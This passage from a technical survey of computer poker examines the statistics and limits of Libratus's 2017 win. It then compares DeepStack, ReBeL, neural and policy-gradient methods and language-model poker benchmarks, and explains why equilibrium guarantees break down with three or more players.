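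Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, which means that if the two sides had been equally strong, luck would have produced a margin this large about once in 5,000 such matches. This implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/game and a 95% confidence interval from about 70 to 225 mbb/game. It is fairly safe to conclude that Libratus had the advantage during this match, but the size of the advantage is much less certain.

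Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* reports that the professionals had cut Libratus's lead to $50,000 by the end of day six, but that it had grown to about $750,000 by the start of the third week. If play was spread evenly, about 84,000 hands had been played by then. In 2015, the professionals had led Claudico by almost the same amount after almost the same number of hands. The university called that result a statistical tie, and by the same standard the 2017 match would also have been a tie if it had stopped at that point.

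Libratus won more than half of its final margin in roughly the last six days, at about 280 mbb/game compared with 90 before. The totals alone don't show whether Libratus improved, the professionals played worse, or luck shifted.

### What the p-value leaves out

The p-value is calculated as if all hands were independent draws from the same distribution, but both sides changed their play during the match. Brown and Sandholm argue in a note that treating the hands as independent is "not entirely inappropriate" because both sides adapted. They say they give the confidence figures only to convey how much results vary, and that 147 mbb/game over 120,000 hands is an unambiguous victory in any case.

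Each hand starts with a fresh shuffle, so good cards in one deal do not make good cards in the next more likely, even if the players have changed their strategies in between. Luck therefore averages out over the match much as it would with fixed strategies. The mirrored deals do link hands to each other, but their results tend to offset, so a test that ignores the mirroring should, if anything, exaggerate the role of luck. Because play changed during the match, the figure of 147 mbb/game is an average over a series of Libratus versions and human plans, and it does not measure the strength of any one version.

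A sample of four people is a more serious limitation, and more hands against the same four would not remove it. The p-value accounts for luck in the cards but not for the choice of opponents. Generalizing from these four to the best humans relies on the judgement of people who know the game, such as Galfond. The match also does not show that Libratus was better than each of the four, because one player's result over 30,000 hands is uncertain by about 155 mbb/game either way, which is more than the average margin.

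Michael Bowling, who led the rival Alberta group, accepted that these professionals were stronger than those his group's program DeepStack had beaten. But in New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players*, he questioned whether people play their best in such a match.

There are reasons to doubt that the match showed the professionals at their best. The four mostly play online, where software displays statistics on an opponent's habits, but they had no such displays in Pittsburgh. They also played with 200 big blinds each, while Les had said in 2015 that online games always start with 100. Near the end, Kim told Engadget that he had played "really bad" the day before, out of frustration, and had made many big mistakes. By then the professionals planned to get through the remaining hands quickly. The organisers did give them each day's hand records to study,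 and Brown credited them with working hard together throughout. Still, the match measured their average play over 20 days, which is different from their best play over a few hours.

During the match, a supercomputer extended Libratus's strategy every night. Brown and Sandholm reply that these overnight repairs work against any opponent, which answers the charge that Libratus was merely tuned to the four professionals. But they do not say how much the repairs contributed to the win, and the experiments in their paper do not compare Libratus with and without them. Without the repairs, Libratus might have won by less or by just as much.

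Outsiders cannot run that test without the program. Brown and Sandholm withheld it but offered further data on request. They also disclosed that they both have a stake in Strategic Machine, a company Sandholm founded that has an exclusive licence to the technology. None of this casts doubt on the chip count, which the professionals accepted. But other researchers can repeat the method only by building their own version, and they cannot look for weaknesses in the program that played.

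### The professionals' plan and why it failed

Each night the four went through the day's hands together, looking for weaknesses. After a good sixth day, they settled on what Kim called a "crazy strategy" of re-raising with every hand before the flop, using a size they had reason to believe Libratus handled badly. Les said they "fired off all day" with it. They lost heavily, which he and Kim attributed partly to bad luck.

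The plan had a sensible target, since Libratus still rounded most unusual bets before the flop, as Claudico had. Sandholm noticed that the professionals became more aggressive early in the hand as the match went on. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, he attributed this to a wish to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus calculated a new strategy. But the self-improver worked on the same early part of the game, and the more often the professionals used a bet size missing from Libratus's strategy, the more likely Libratus was to have a response to it by the next morning.

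Kim told Aupperlee (2017), in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, that the team was "one step behind" every day because each apparent weakness they found in Libratus either had never been real or was fixed by the time they returned to it.

Kim's two explanations are hard to tell apart using the results alone. At the variance implied by the p-value, luck alone could raise or lower the four players' combined total for one day by about 200,000 chips, so a day's result could easily mislead them about whether a plan was good. McAulay complained that without his usual statistics he could not tell whether Libratus was really folding less or he was being "paranoid", and he said the uncertainty cost the team a lot of money. Some of the professionals also suspected that Libratus played differently against each of them or adapted to them during a session. According to Engadget,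 neither was true.

The professionals found the range of bets hardest to handle. Kim said that most people use one or two bet sizes in a given situation, while Libratus mixed ten or fifteen, some a tenth of the pot and others as much as twenty times the pot. To use many sizes well, a player has to spread strong and weak hands across all of them in the right proportions, as in the river example but with far more combinations. The professionals doubted that a person could copy this.

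### Four heads against a two-player guarantee

Sharing everything they learned would have gained the four professionals nothing against an exact equilibrium strategy. The two-player guarantee holds even against an opponent who knows the strategy completely, which is the most that shared research could reveal. Each hand had only one professional in it, so the guarantee would have covered each of the four matches separately. Even with the best strategy the group could devise, each professional would have averaged no more than zero over both seats.

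The same reasoning applies to an imperfect strategy. If Libratus was exploitable for *e* mbb/game, an opponent who knew its strategy perfectly could win at most *e* per hand on average, whether playing alone or as part of a team. Sharing observations helps players approach that limit sooner, because four players see four times as many of the program's actions in a day as one player would.

A professional who learned his mirrored partner's cards during play would have known Libratus's cards, and no equilibrium strategy protects against that. Keeping the partners in separate rooms prevented this.

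### How far the result reaches

After the match, Sandholm said that the best AI had surpassed the best humans at strategic reasoning with imperfect information. The match supports that claim for one game with two players, a fixed number of chips and exact rules. Libratus's algorithms are not specific to poker, but the professionals tested them only at poker, so the match does not show that they would surpass humans at other kinds of strategic reasoning.

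The match also did not test how well Libratus would do against weak players, since all four opponents were professionals. Sandholm and Brown said that the program kept no statistics on its opponents and never looked at their cards, even when both sides showed them at the end of a hand. A human specialist who adjusts to a beginner's habits might well win more from that beginner than Libratus could.

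The result also puts no upper limit on what Libratus could lose. As with local best response, an opponent's winnings can only set a lower bound on exploitability. The professionals lost on average, so their bound is negative, which gives no information because exploitability can never be below zero.

The four professionals' failure to beat Libratus in 20 days is good evidence that it had no weakness that people could find and use in that time, but much poorer evidence about the weaknesses that a computer with access to its strategy might find. The 2015 match suggests that even professionals who find a program's weaknesses may win only a small part of what it could lose. The professionals in that match identified and deliberately attacked Claudico's weaknesses, and won 92 mbb/game. Local best response won more than 3,000 mbb/game from each of the competition programs that Lisý and Bowling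 tested. Claudico was not among them, and its river play was probably better than theirs. But if it was even a third as exploitable, the professionals won less than a tenth of what they could have.

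## Neural networks in place of hand-built abstractions

DeepStack, from the University of Alberta, beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in the last weeks of 2016, before Libratus did. It calculated a new strategy at every decision, without the kind of precomputed blueprint that Libratus followed for the first two betting rounds. It used a neural network to estimate the value of play beyond the point where its calculation stopped. Later programs relied more on neural networks, and some did no such calculation during play. Comparing these programs with Libratus helps show which parts of its method were necessary for its success.

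### DeepStack's calculation at every decision

A chess-style search that stops early fails in poker because the value of a position depends on how often each player would have reached it with each hand. DeepStack's network therefore takes as input the pot, the shared cards and the probability of every private hand for both players, and estimates the value of each hand. CFR changes the strategies at each iteration, which changes the probabilities at the edge of the search, so the program runs the network again.

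DeepStack also does not need the opponent's past strategy as an input. Between decisions it stores the probability of each of its own hands, given how it has played so far, and a limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with each of theirs. At its next decision it uses those limits as the fixed payoffs for re-solving. DeepStack re-solves from the start of the hand, whereas Libratus usually waited until the turn. Each calculation starts from the opponent's actual bet, so DeepStack never rounds it to a nearby size.

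*Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* gives the program's search settings. Before the flop and on the flop, the search stopped at the end of the betting round, and the network supplied the values there. From the turn onwards, DeepStack calculated to the end of the hand. It ran 1,000 iterations of CFR per decision (2,000 on the river) and left the early ones out of the average. Decisions before the flop needed the most computation, because 22,100 different flops can follow. The team therefore trained another network to estimate the average over all flops, used it for the first 980 iterations, and evaluated every flop only in the last 20. DeepStack ran on ordinary hardware with one GPU and typically played at least as fast as a person.

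DeepStack still used some hand-built simplifications alongside its neural networks. It merged similar hands on the river when it searched from the turn, and it considered only a few bet sizes. In a test on 100 random river situations, cutting nine bet sizes to two (a pot-sized bet and all-in) made the tree nine times smaller but raised the error in the estimated values from 18 to 26 mbb/game. The choice of sizes also mattered, since the error was 58 mbb/game with a half-pot bet in place of the pot-sized one.

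### The match against 33 professionals

The International Federation of Poker helped the Alberta team recruit 33 professionals from 17 countries. The professionals played DeepStack online between 7 November and 12 December 2016, at up to four tables at once, and each had four weeks to complete 3,000 hands. The three best finishers won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Only 11 players completed all their hands, one of them late. Over all 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 mbb/game, with a 95% confidence interval of ±220.

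The team narrowed this margin of error with AIVAT, a way of scoring poker matches that removes much of the luck. AIVAT starts from rough estimates of what each position is worth. Whenever the dealer turns a card or the program picks an action at random, AIVAT compares the estimated value after the actual outcome with the average over all possible outcomes, then subtracts the difference from the score. These differences average zero, so poor estimates remove less luck but don't bias the score. DeepStack won 486 ± 40 mbb/game by this measure. Without AIVAT, a margin of error that narrow would have taken about 30 times as many hands.

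Brown and Sandholm objected that DeepStack's developers had not shown that it could beat the leading earlier programs, and that the program's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game.

The individual results support the first objection. Two of the 11 finishers lost more than 1,000 mbb/game, which is worse than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. But the five strongest finishers lost 142 mbb/game on average, close to the 147 that Libratus won from its four specialists. This comparison is rough, because selecting the best results afterwards makes DeepStack look weaker than it was. The conditions, though, favoured DeepStack. Its opponents had 3,000 hands each, so they had far less opportunity to find weaknesses than the Pittsburgh team, who played 30,000 hands each and reviewed them together every night.

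On the second objection, the Alberta team argued that matches between programs are a poor guide to how close a strategy is to equilibrium, so they tested DeepStack with local best response. Local best response lost to DeepStack in all four settings they tried, by 383 to 775 mbb/game. In the setting where it lost 775, it had won 4,675 mbb/game from Hyperborean 2014. DeepStack therefore lacked the gross weaknesses of the older programs. But local best response can miss weaknesses, so its failure does not show that DeepStack was close to an equilibrium.

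### ReBeL and search over shared beliefs

DeepStack's developers trained its networks on randomly generated situations, many of which would never come up in good play. In 2020, Noam Brown and three colleagues at Facebook introduced ReBeL, which learned from situations that arose in its own games.

Self-play in chess is simple because both players see the position. ReBeL creates a similar shared position in poker. Suppose both players announced their strategies in advance but kept their cards hidden. After each action, an onlooker could calculate how likely each player was to hold each hand. Those probabilities, together with the pot and the shared cards, make up a public belief state, which both players know. ReBeL runs CFR from the current belief state to a limited depth, and a network estimates the values of the states where the search stops. ReBeL adds the value it finds for the starting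 state to the network's training data, moves on to a later state and repeats the process. As the network's estimates improve, the search becomes more accurate and produces better training data.

ReBeL beat Dong Kim, who had also played Claudico and Libratus, by 165 mbb/game over 7,500 hands. The standard error was 69, so the result is consistent with Libratus's margin of 147 but is weak evidence of which program was stronger.

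GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program with some of the same components, now serves as a standard opponent for research. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* describes it as combining equilibrium-finding algorithms with deep learning and calculating its strategy during play. It learned from hundreds of millions of hands of self-play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 194 ± 41 mbb/game over 150,000 hands. Libratus's blueprint and overnight repairs were therefore not essential to strong play, though DeepStack, ReBeL and GTO Wizard AI all share its other main component, calculation during the hand.

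### Networks that predict regret

Deep CFR, which Brown, Sandholm and two colleagues published in 2019, uses a network to predict the regret totals that ordinary CFR keeps in a table. On each iteration, it samples part of the game, computes the regrets there and stores them. It then trains a new network on the stored examples, and regret matching turns the network's predictions into the next strategy. A second network, with a separate store, produces the average strategy.

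A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar hands, so it can produce a strategy for hands that were not in its training data. This serves the same purpose as an abstraction, but no one has to decide which hands to merge. In a version of limit hold'em that ends after the flop, Deep CFR performed about as well as a hand-built abstraction with 3.6 million groups.

The faster variants of CFR do not fit this design easily. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after each iteration, so each new total depends on the previous one and is not simply a weighted sum of past regrets. In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) solved this by training each network on the previous network's output. They set negative predictions to zero, discount the rest and add the latest results.

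CFR weights each regret by a probability that can be tiny after a long sequence of bets, and networks have trouble learning numbers that differ by many orders of magnitude. Xu and colleagues therefore also drop the weight and have the network predict the advantage, which is how much more an action earns than the current strategy does from the same point.

The two new methods approached equilibrium faster than earlier neural versions of CFR in most of eight small games. In the hold'em game that ends after the flop, they won 11.6 and 11.3 chips on average over 20,000 matches against five rule-based opponents, while a version of Deep CFR lost 7.8. That version was weaker than the original 2019 program because it followed only one action at each decision, whereas the original tries every action for one player. Results against fixed rules also don't measure exploitability.

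Fu and colleagues keep the table but let each hand belong partly to several groups. In their example, two hands on the flop each have a pair and four spades, but one is slightly stronger because the king of spades would give it a straight flush. With ordinary grouping, the program must either treat the two hands as identical or learn about each separately. Their method stores a small number of reference strategies and gives every hand its own weighted mixture of them, so the two hands share most of what the program learns. With the same memory and number of iterations, their strategies were less exploitable than those from the grouping method Libratus used.

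### The case for ordinary self-play

Policy-gradient methods, the standard tools of reinforcement learning, train a network that gives a probability for each action. The network plays against itself, and training raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. These methods need neither regret tables nor search. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used version, limits how much the strategy can change in one update.

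Many researchers doubted that this could work in games with hidden information, because each player adapts to the other's latest strategy. This can produce endless cycles like those in the river example, and plain self-play has no averaging step to cancel them. One remedy is regularization, a penalty that pulls every strategy towards random play and damps the cycles. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) that, in two-player zero-sum games, at least one of the strategies such a method produces during training comes close to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. That equilibrium is slightly more random than the true one, so in practice programmers reduce the penalty as training goes on.

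The broadest experimental support comes from Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They did more than 7,000 training runs and calculated exact exploitability in five large games. They compared PPO and related generic policy-gradient methods with neural versions of CFR, fictitious play (which learns replies to the opponent's average past play) and double oracle (which builds up a pool of strategies by adding best replies). None of these three families outperformed the policy-gradient methods.

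Xu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their tests, two policy-gradient methods reached an exploitability of 0.01 in Kuhn poker but did poorly in more complex games. Both methods date from 2018, however, and Xu and colleagues did not test PPO, so their results count against those older algorithms more than against policy-gradient methods in general. Neither comparison settles the question for no-limit hold'em, where payoffs vary enormously from hand to hand and nobody can calculate exploitability exactly.

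### Noise from the opponent's random choices

PPO has a weakness in poker because players need to mix their actions. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, traced this weakness to how PPO estimates advantages. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), in which a second network, the critic, estimates the value of each position. GAE then adds up the changes in value from the chosen action to the end of the game, usually giving later changes less weight. The first change reflects the action itself. The later changes help correct the critic's errors, but they also include the luck of everything that happened afterwards.

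In the river example, the caller calls half the time at equilibrium, so a bluff with a worthless hand earns 0 on average, the same as checking, and its true advantage is 0. But if later changes count in full, GAE estimates the bluff's advantage in a single training hand as +100 chips when the caller folds and −100 when the caller calls, even if the critic's value for every position is exact. The estimates are right on average, but it takes about 10,000 bluffs to bring the standard error down to one chip.

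In poker this noise lasts throughout training because a player at equilibrium has to keep mixing its actions, whereas in chess it fades as the player learns to settle on one move in each position.

Fan and Farina's remedy relies on both players being copies of the same program, so the probability that the caller calls is known. Their critic estimates a value for each action as well as each position. In the example, it can average the values of the caller's two choices, ½ × 100 + ½ × (−100) = 0, which gives every bluff the correct estimate. This removes the noise from the caller's choices but introduces any errors in the critic. Fan and Farina proved that the trade is an improvement if the critic is accurate enough. In matching pennies, a guessing game played for one unit, an error below a quarter of a unit is sufficient.

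The resulting algorithm, VRPO, was tested on hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex and on liar's dice. These games have 23 million to 52 million information sets, compared with 936 for Leduc hold'em. In every game, VRPO was more than 15% less exploitable than four tuned policy-gradient baselines, and it used about 5% more computation. The experiment did not include any version of CFR.

In full no-limit hold'em, VRPO trained for 63 hours on four GPUs and then played Slumbot without using search during play. It won 33 ± 19 mbb/hand over a million hands, which Fan and Farina do not regard as a decisive win. GTO Wizard AI, which does search during play, beat Slumbot by almost six times as much. The two programs differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to search, but VRPO's result is not evidence that a program can play at the highest level without it.

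Policy-gradient self-play has a clearer advantage in games with far more hidden information than poker. A hold'em player has at most 1,326 possible private hands, few enough for a search to track them all. In Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, an average information set contains about 10²³ possibilities. After about 55 hours of training, VRPO beat the previous best Dou Dizhu program. Fan and Farina describe Ataraxos, a program that combines this kind of learning with search and plays the board game Stratego far better than any human.

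### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models learn about poker mainly from text, including strategy books and discussions of output from solvers, which are programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* tested how well the models apply that knowledge in play. In March 2026, its developers had 14 models and model settings each play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI and scored the results with AIVAT. The models had no solvers, calculators or other tools.

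All of them lost. GPT-5.3, at its highest reasoning setting, lost the least, at 160 ± 30 mbb/game. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 1,362. Part of the problem was misreading. GPT-5.3 mistook its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits.

The models were also predictable. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the flop only with its very best hands, so an alert opponent could have folded almost any weaker hand in response. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it did not exploit this. The 160 mbb/game is therefore only a lower bound on what GPT-5.3 could lose.

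Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had ten models play one another instead. Each pair played 20,000 hands, 900,000 in total, with every sequence of cards dealt twice and the seats swapped the second time. The models again had no tools, but they could see up to 99 earlier hands against the same opponent, including that opponent's cards. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 466 mbb/game. Much of the winners' profit may have come from the weakest player, GPT-5 mini, which lost 949 mbb/game.

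Three models took part in both tests. The table gives their results in mbb/game.

| Model | Against nine other language models | Against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +271 | −600 ± 151 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +176 | −223 ± 101 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −152 | −301 ± 75 |

Grok 4 did best of the three against other language models and worst against the near-equilibrium program. It lost to that program about as much as a player who never puts in a chip voluntarily. The tests used different stack sizes and prompts, which may explain some of the reversal. Even so, a high rank among language models is a poor guide to results against a near-equilibrium opponent.

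Better instructions can reduce the losses. For *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) wrote a program that classifies each situation, retrieves advice written by expert players and limits the model to a few reasonable actions. Each model played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, again scored with AIVAT. The ranges are one standard error.

| Player | Ordinary prompt (mbb/hand) | With expert rules (mbb/hand) |
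|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Rules without a language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

GPT-5.5 alone and the rules alone each lost 132, but GPT-5.5 with the rules lost only 57. That gain of 75 has a standard error of about 33, so it is probably real. For Opus 4.7, the standard error is 70, nearly as large as the gain. The models could not consult a solver during play, but they had some solver knowledge indirectly, because the experts who wrote the rules had studied solver strategies and included tables of how often to raise, call or fold before the flop.

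*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use tools. According to Li and colleagues, the system queries an external solver for the right action in limit hold'em. Strong results from such a system reflect how well a model uses a solver more than its own judgement at poker.

These tests against GTO Wizard AI date from spring 2026, and newer models have since appeared. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (November 2026) rated 28 models at two-player no-limit hold'em. GPT-6 Astra came first with an Elo rating of 439, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 417 and GPT-5.5 at 412, though the 95% ranges for all three overlap. These ratings compare the models only with one another, so they don't show how much the newer models would improve on GPT-5.5's loss of 132 mbb/hand to GTO Wizard AI.

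## Why the guarantees fail with three or more players

With two players, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, and CFR's average strategies approach an equilibrium. With three players, poker is still zero-sum, but an equilibrium strategy can lose on average, and all the players can have low regret without being near an equilibrium. Computer scientists also know no efficient way to find an equilibrium in such games. Solving one of these problems would not solve the others. For example, a fast method for computing equilibria would not help a player whose opponents had picked a different equilibrium.

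### Equilibrium strategies that do not fit together

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the loss of protection with the Lemonade Stand Game. Each player picks a point on a ring without seeing the others' choices, and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. At equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many such arrangements.

Suppose the ring is a clock face and there are three players. One equilibrium puts them at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, another at 1, 5 and 9, and another at 2, 6 and 10. If one player goes to 12, the next to 5 and the last to 10, each has followed a different equilibrium, and the players at 10 and 12 are two hours apart instead of four. The player at 12 would do better at 1:30, three and a half hours from both rivals. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, the players can take their strategies from different equilibria and the result is still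 an equilibrium.

Agreeing on one equilibrium in advance would prevent this mismatch, but it would not make the players safe. An equilibrium only ensures that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and with three players, two opponents can change at once. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, show the danger with a game called Offense-Defense. One player, the defender, chooses whether to defend or relax. The other two, the attackers, each choose whether to attack the defender or the other attacker. A defender who relaxes loses a chip to each player who attacks them, while one who defends loses nothing. An attacker who attacks the other attacker wins a chip from them if they are attacking the defender. If the attackers attack each other, nobody wins anything.

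In one equilibrium, the defender relaxes and the attackers target each other, so all three earn 0. If one attacker targets the defender instead, that attacker wins a chip from the defender but loses one to the other attacker, and so still earns 0. The other attacker now earns one chip, and would earn the same by switching too. If both switch, each wins a chip and the defender loses two. The attackers can reach this outcome without an agreement, because neither switch lowers the payoff of the player who makes it.

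### Three-player Kuhn poker

The same things happen under ordinary poker rules. Three-player Kuhn poker uses four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The players then take turns to check or bet one chip. After a bet, the others must call or fold. The highest card among the players who have not folded wins the pot.

Each player has four possible cards and four betting situations, so a full set of strategies for all three players consists of 48 probabilities. In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (2013), Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant fixed 21 of these with simple rules, such as always calling with the 4 and never calling with the 1. They then ran a sampled form of CFR from different random seeds, looked for patterns in the results, and derived an infinite family of equilibria, which they proved correct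 algebraically. They left open whether the game has other equilibria.

Player 1 always checks first in this family, but Player 2 has a choice. The table shows average winnings at the two extremes of that choice, in thousandths of a chip per hand.

| Player 2's play after Player 1 checks | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bets | −20.8 | −20.8 | +41.7 |
| Always bets the 4, and bets the 1 and the 2 a quarter of the time each | −31.3 | −20.8 | +52.1 |

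Player 2 earns the same either way, but the second strategy moves about 10 thousandths of a chip per hand from Player 1 to Player 3, which increases Player 1's losses by half. Player 1 has made no mistake and has no better reply, because both rows are equilibria. This could not happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where each player's result is the same in every equilibrium.

Szafron and colleagues also found that strategies from different equilibria in the family can do badly together. Player 3 bluffs only with the 2 in some of these equilibria and only with the 1 in others. In the second kind, Player 2 can call some bets while holding the 2. Suppose Player 2 expects bluffs with the 1 and calls with the 2 one time in eight after Player 1 folds, but Player 3 bluffs only with the 2. Because Player 2 holds that card, Player 3 must be betting with the 4, and every such call loses. Player 2's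 average loss rises from 20.8 to 31.3 thousandths of a chip, although all three players are using equilibrium strategies.

Player 2 can guarantee the best available worst-case result by bluffing equally often with the 1 and the 2, and Player 3 can do so by never bluffing with the 1. But this guarantee depends on all three players staying within the family of equilibria, and a real opponent may not.

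A player's freedom to move money between opponents depends partly on the size of the pot. *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards* (Billingham, 2018) shows that with four cards, the standard starting pot of three chips is a special case that allows a range of equilibria. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) finds free transfers only at pots of 3, 3.5 and 5 chips in a simpler version where the lowest card must always check or fold. But when only Player 3 may bet first, *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) shows that Player 1 can move profit from Player 2 to Player 3 at every pot size above about 6.8 chips.

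Multiple equilibria do not require special pot sizes. In the version with the inactive low card, three different equilibria coexist across three ranges of pot size. With larger decks, Billingham found as many as 24 at once. Decks of more than five cards also produced a bet that is impossible in two-player poker, in which a player with a middling card bluffs one opponent while hoping the other calls.

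Players who learn from experience may not reach any of these equilibria. Billingham modelled three players who continuously adjust their betting and calling towards higher profits. Play never settled at an equilibrium from any of the other starting points tried. Instead, it cycled or went through long chaotic phases, depending on the pot. But the players' average profits stayed close to those of one of the equilibria.

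### Equilibrium play against actual opponents

Whether equilibrium play wins at a three-player table therefore has to be tested by experiment. In *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) played an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker against ten programs that students had written for a class project, using neural networks, CFR, opponent modelling and hand-written rules. Each group of three programs played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six seating orders, with each seat dealt the same cards in every order.

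The equilibrium program came first with about 281,000 chips, ahead of the best student program with 254,000. An equilibrium strategy from the other end of the same family of equilibria did equally well. The lead is less certain than these figures suggest, because the published totals add up to about −177,000 chips instead of zero.

*Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick, 2022) reports a later experiment with a different winner, a program that adapts to its opponents. The other entrants were three exact equilibrium programs and ten student programs. For the first 100 hands of a match, the adaptive program followed an equilibrium strategy while keeping ten guesses at each opponent's strategy in each seat. After every hand, it gave more weight to the guesses that fitted the opponents' play. Once the 100 hands were over, it played the most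 profitable reply to the weighted average of its guesses.

Ganzfried and colleagues ran the tournament twice, drawing the initial guesses from around an equilibrium in one run and from around random play in the other. The table gives average winnings in thousandths of a chip per hand.

| Program | Guesses start near equilibrium | Guesses start near random play |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive program | 48 | −54 |
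| Equilibrium, Player 2 never bets first | 37 | 47 |
| Equilibrium, middle of the family | 35 | 44 |
| Equilibrium, Player 2 bets most often | 30 | 40 |
| Best student program | 34 | 46 |
| Worst student program | −172 | −175 |

The standard errors in the first run were at most 0.6, so luck does not explain the adaptive program's lead. One equilibrium program finished behind two of the students. But the adaptive program's success depended on a good starting point. When its guesses began near random play, it dropped to second to last, and all three equilibrium programs earned about 10 more than before. In this game, it was better to use an equilibrium as a first estimate of how opponents play, and correct it by observation, than to play it unchanged.

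The result may not carry over to hold'em. In three-player Kuhn poker, a player has only 16 combinations of card and betting situation in each seat, so a match of 3,000 hands reveals a great deal about how an opponent plays. In no-limit hold'em, most situations never come up twice. Ganzfried and colleagues also warned in their 2018 paper that a sophisticated opponent can deceive a program that models its opponents. The student programs in these tournaments were varied, but neither experiment tested them for that kind of deception.

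### Why equilibria are hard to find

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his theorem gives no efficient way to find one. Two-player zero-sum games have efficient methods, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Computer scientists have strong evidence that no such method exists for other games in general.

The evidence rests on a class of problems called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but may take a very long time to find. In the standard example, the task is to find the end of any path in a huge network of separate one-way paths, given the start of one. That path must end, but following it could take exponentially many steps. A PPAD problem is PPAD-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in PPAD. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

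Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, and two pairs of researchers soon extended the result to three. Chen, Deng and Teng then proved it for two players whose payoffs need not add up to zero, in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). With three or more players, equilibrium probabilities may be irrational numbers, which cannot be written out in full, so the proofs for those games allow a tiny error. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts that finding the exact equilibrium of a three-player game is complete for FIXP, a class of problems that ask for an exact fixed point, meaning a value that a given function leaves unchanged.

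The two-player result matters for poker because adding a third player can make any two-player game zero-sum. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Both earn 2 if they match on A, 1 if they match on B, and nothing if they differ. Adding a third player who makes no choices and pays the others' winnings makes this game zero-sum.

| Choices of the first two players | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
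|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Both choose B | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| They differ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no decisions and receives the negative of the other two players' total payoff. The first two players face the same decisions as before, so a method that solved all three-player zero-sum games quickly would also solve all two-player games quickly, including those that Chen, Deng and Teng proved hard. The zero-sum condition no longer helps because the first two players can both gain at the third's expense.

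Settling for an approximate equilibrium does not remove the difficulty. Chen, Deng and Teng's result also covers approximations whose error shrinks as a fixed power of the game's size. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, went further and proved a lower limit on the time needed even when the permitted error stays the same however large the game becomes. For two players with *n* actions each, the time grows roughly as

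*n*^(log *n*)

For 1,000 actions, this is about 10³⁰ steps (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants), compared with a billion for *n*³. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta had already published an algorithm that takes about this long, so there is little room for a faster one.

Rubinstein's limit for two players depends on the unproved assumption that the path problem takes close to exponential time. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures, calls it "far from clear" whether this is true. For games with many players, Rubinstein also proved that any method that learns the payoffs by looking them up needs a number of look-ups that grows exponentially with the number of players. This severely limits such methods in a market with thousands of traders, but it implies little about a six-seat poker table.

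The hard cases also don't depend on carefully chosen payoffs. Chen, Deng and Teng had conjectured that adding enough random noise to every payoff would make two-player games easy to solve. *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (2020) disproves this, under the usual assumption that PPAD problems are hard.

All these theorems concern the hardest games of a given size, so they do not show that any particular poker game is hard. Szafron and colleagues found equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker largely by studying CFR's output. But for general games with more than two players, Brown and Sandholm report that even the best method guaranteed to find an equilibrium works only when each player has just a few strategies.

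### Low regret without an equilibrium

CFR still drives average regret towards zero with any number of players, but the proof that low regret gives an equilibrium fails. That proof relied on the two players' average winnings, *m* and −*m*, cancelling out. In the matching game above, the first two players' winnings don't cancel, because the third player pays for both.

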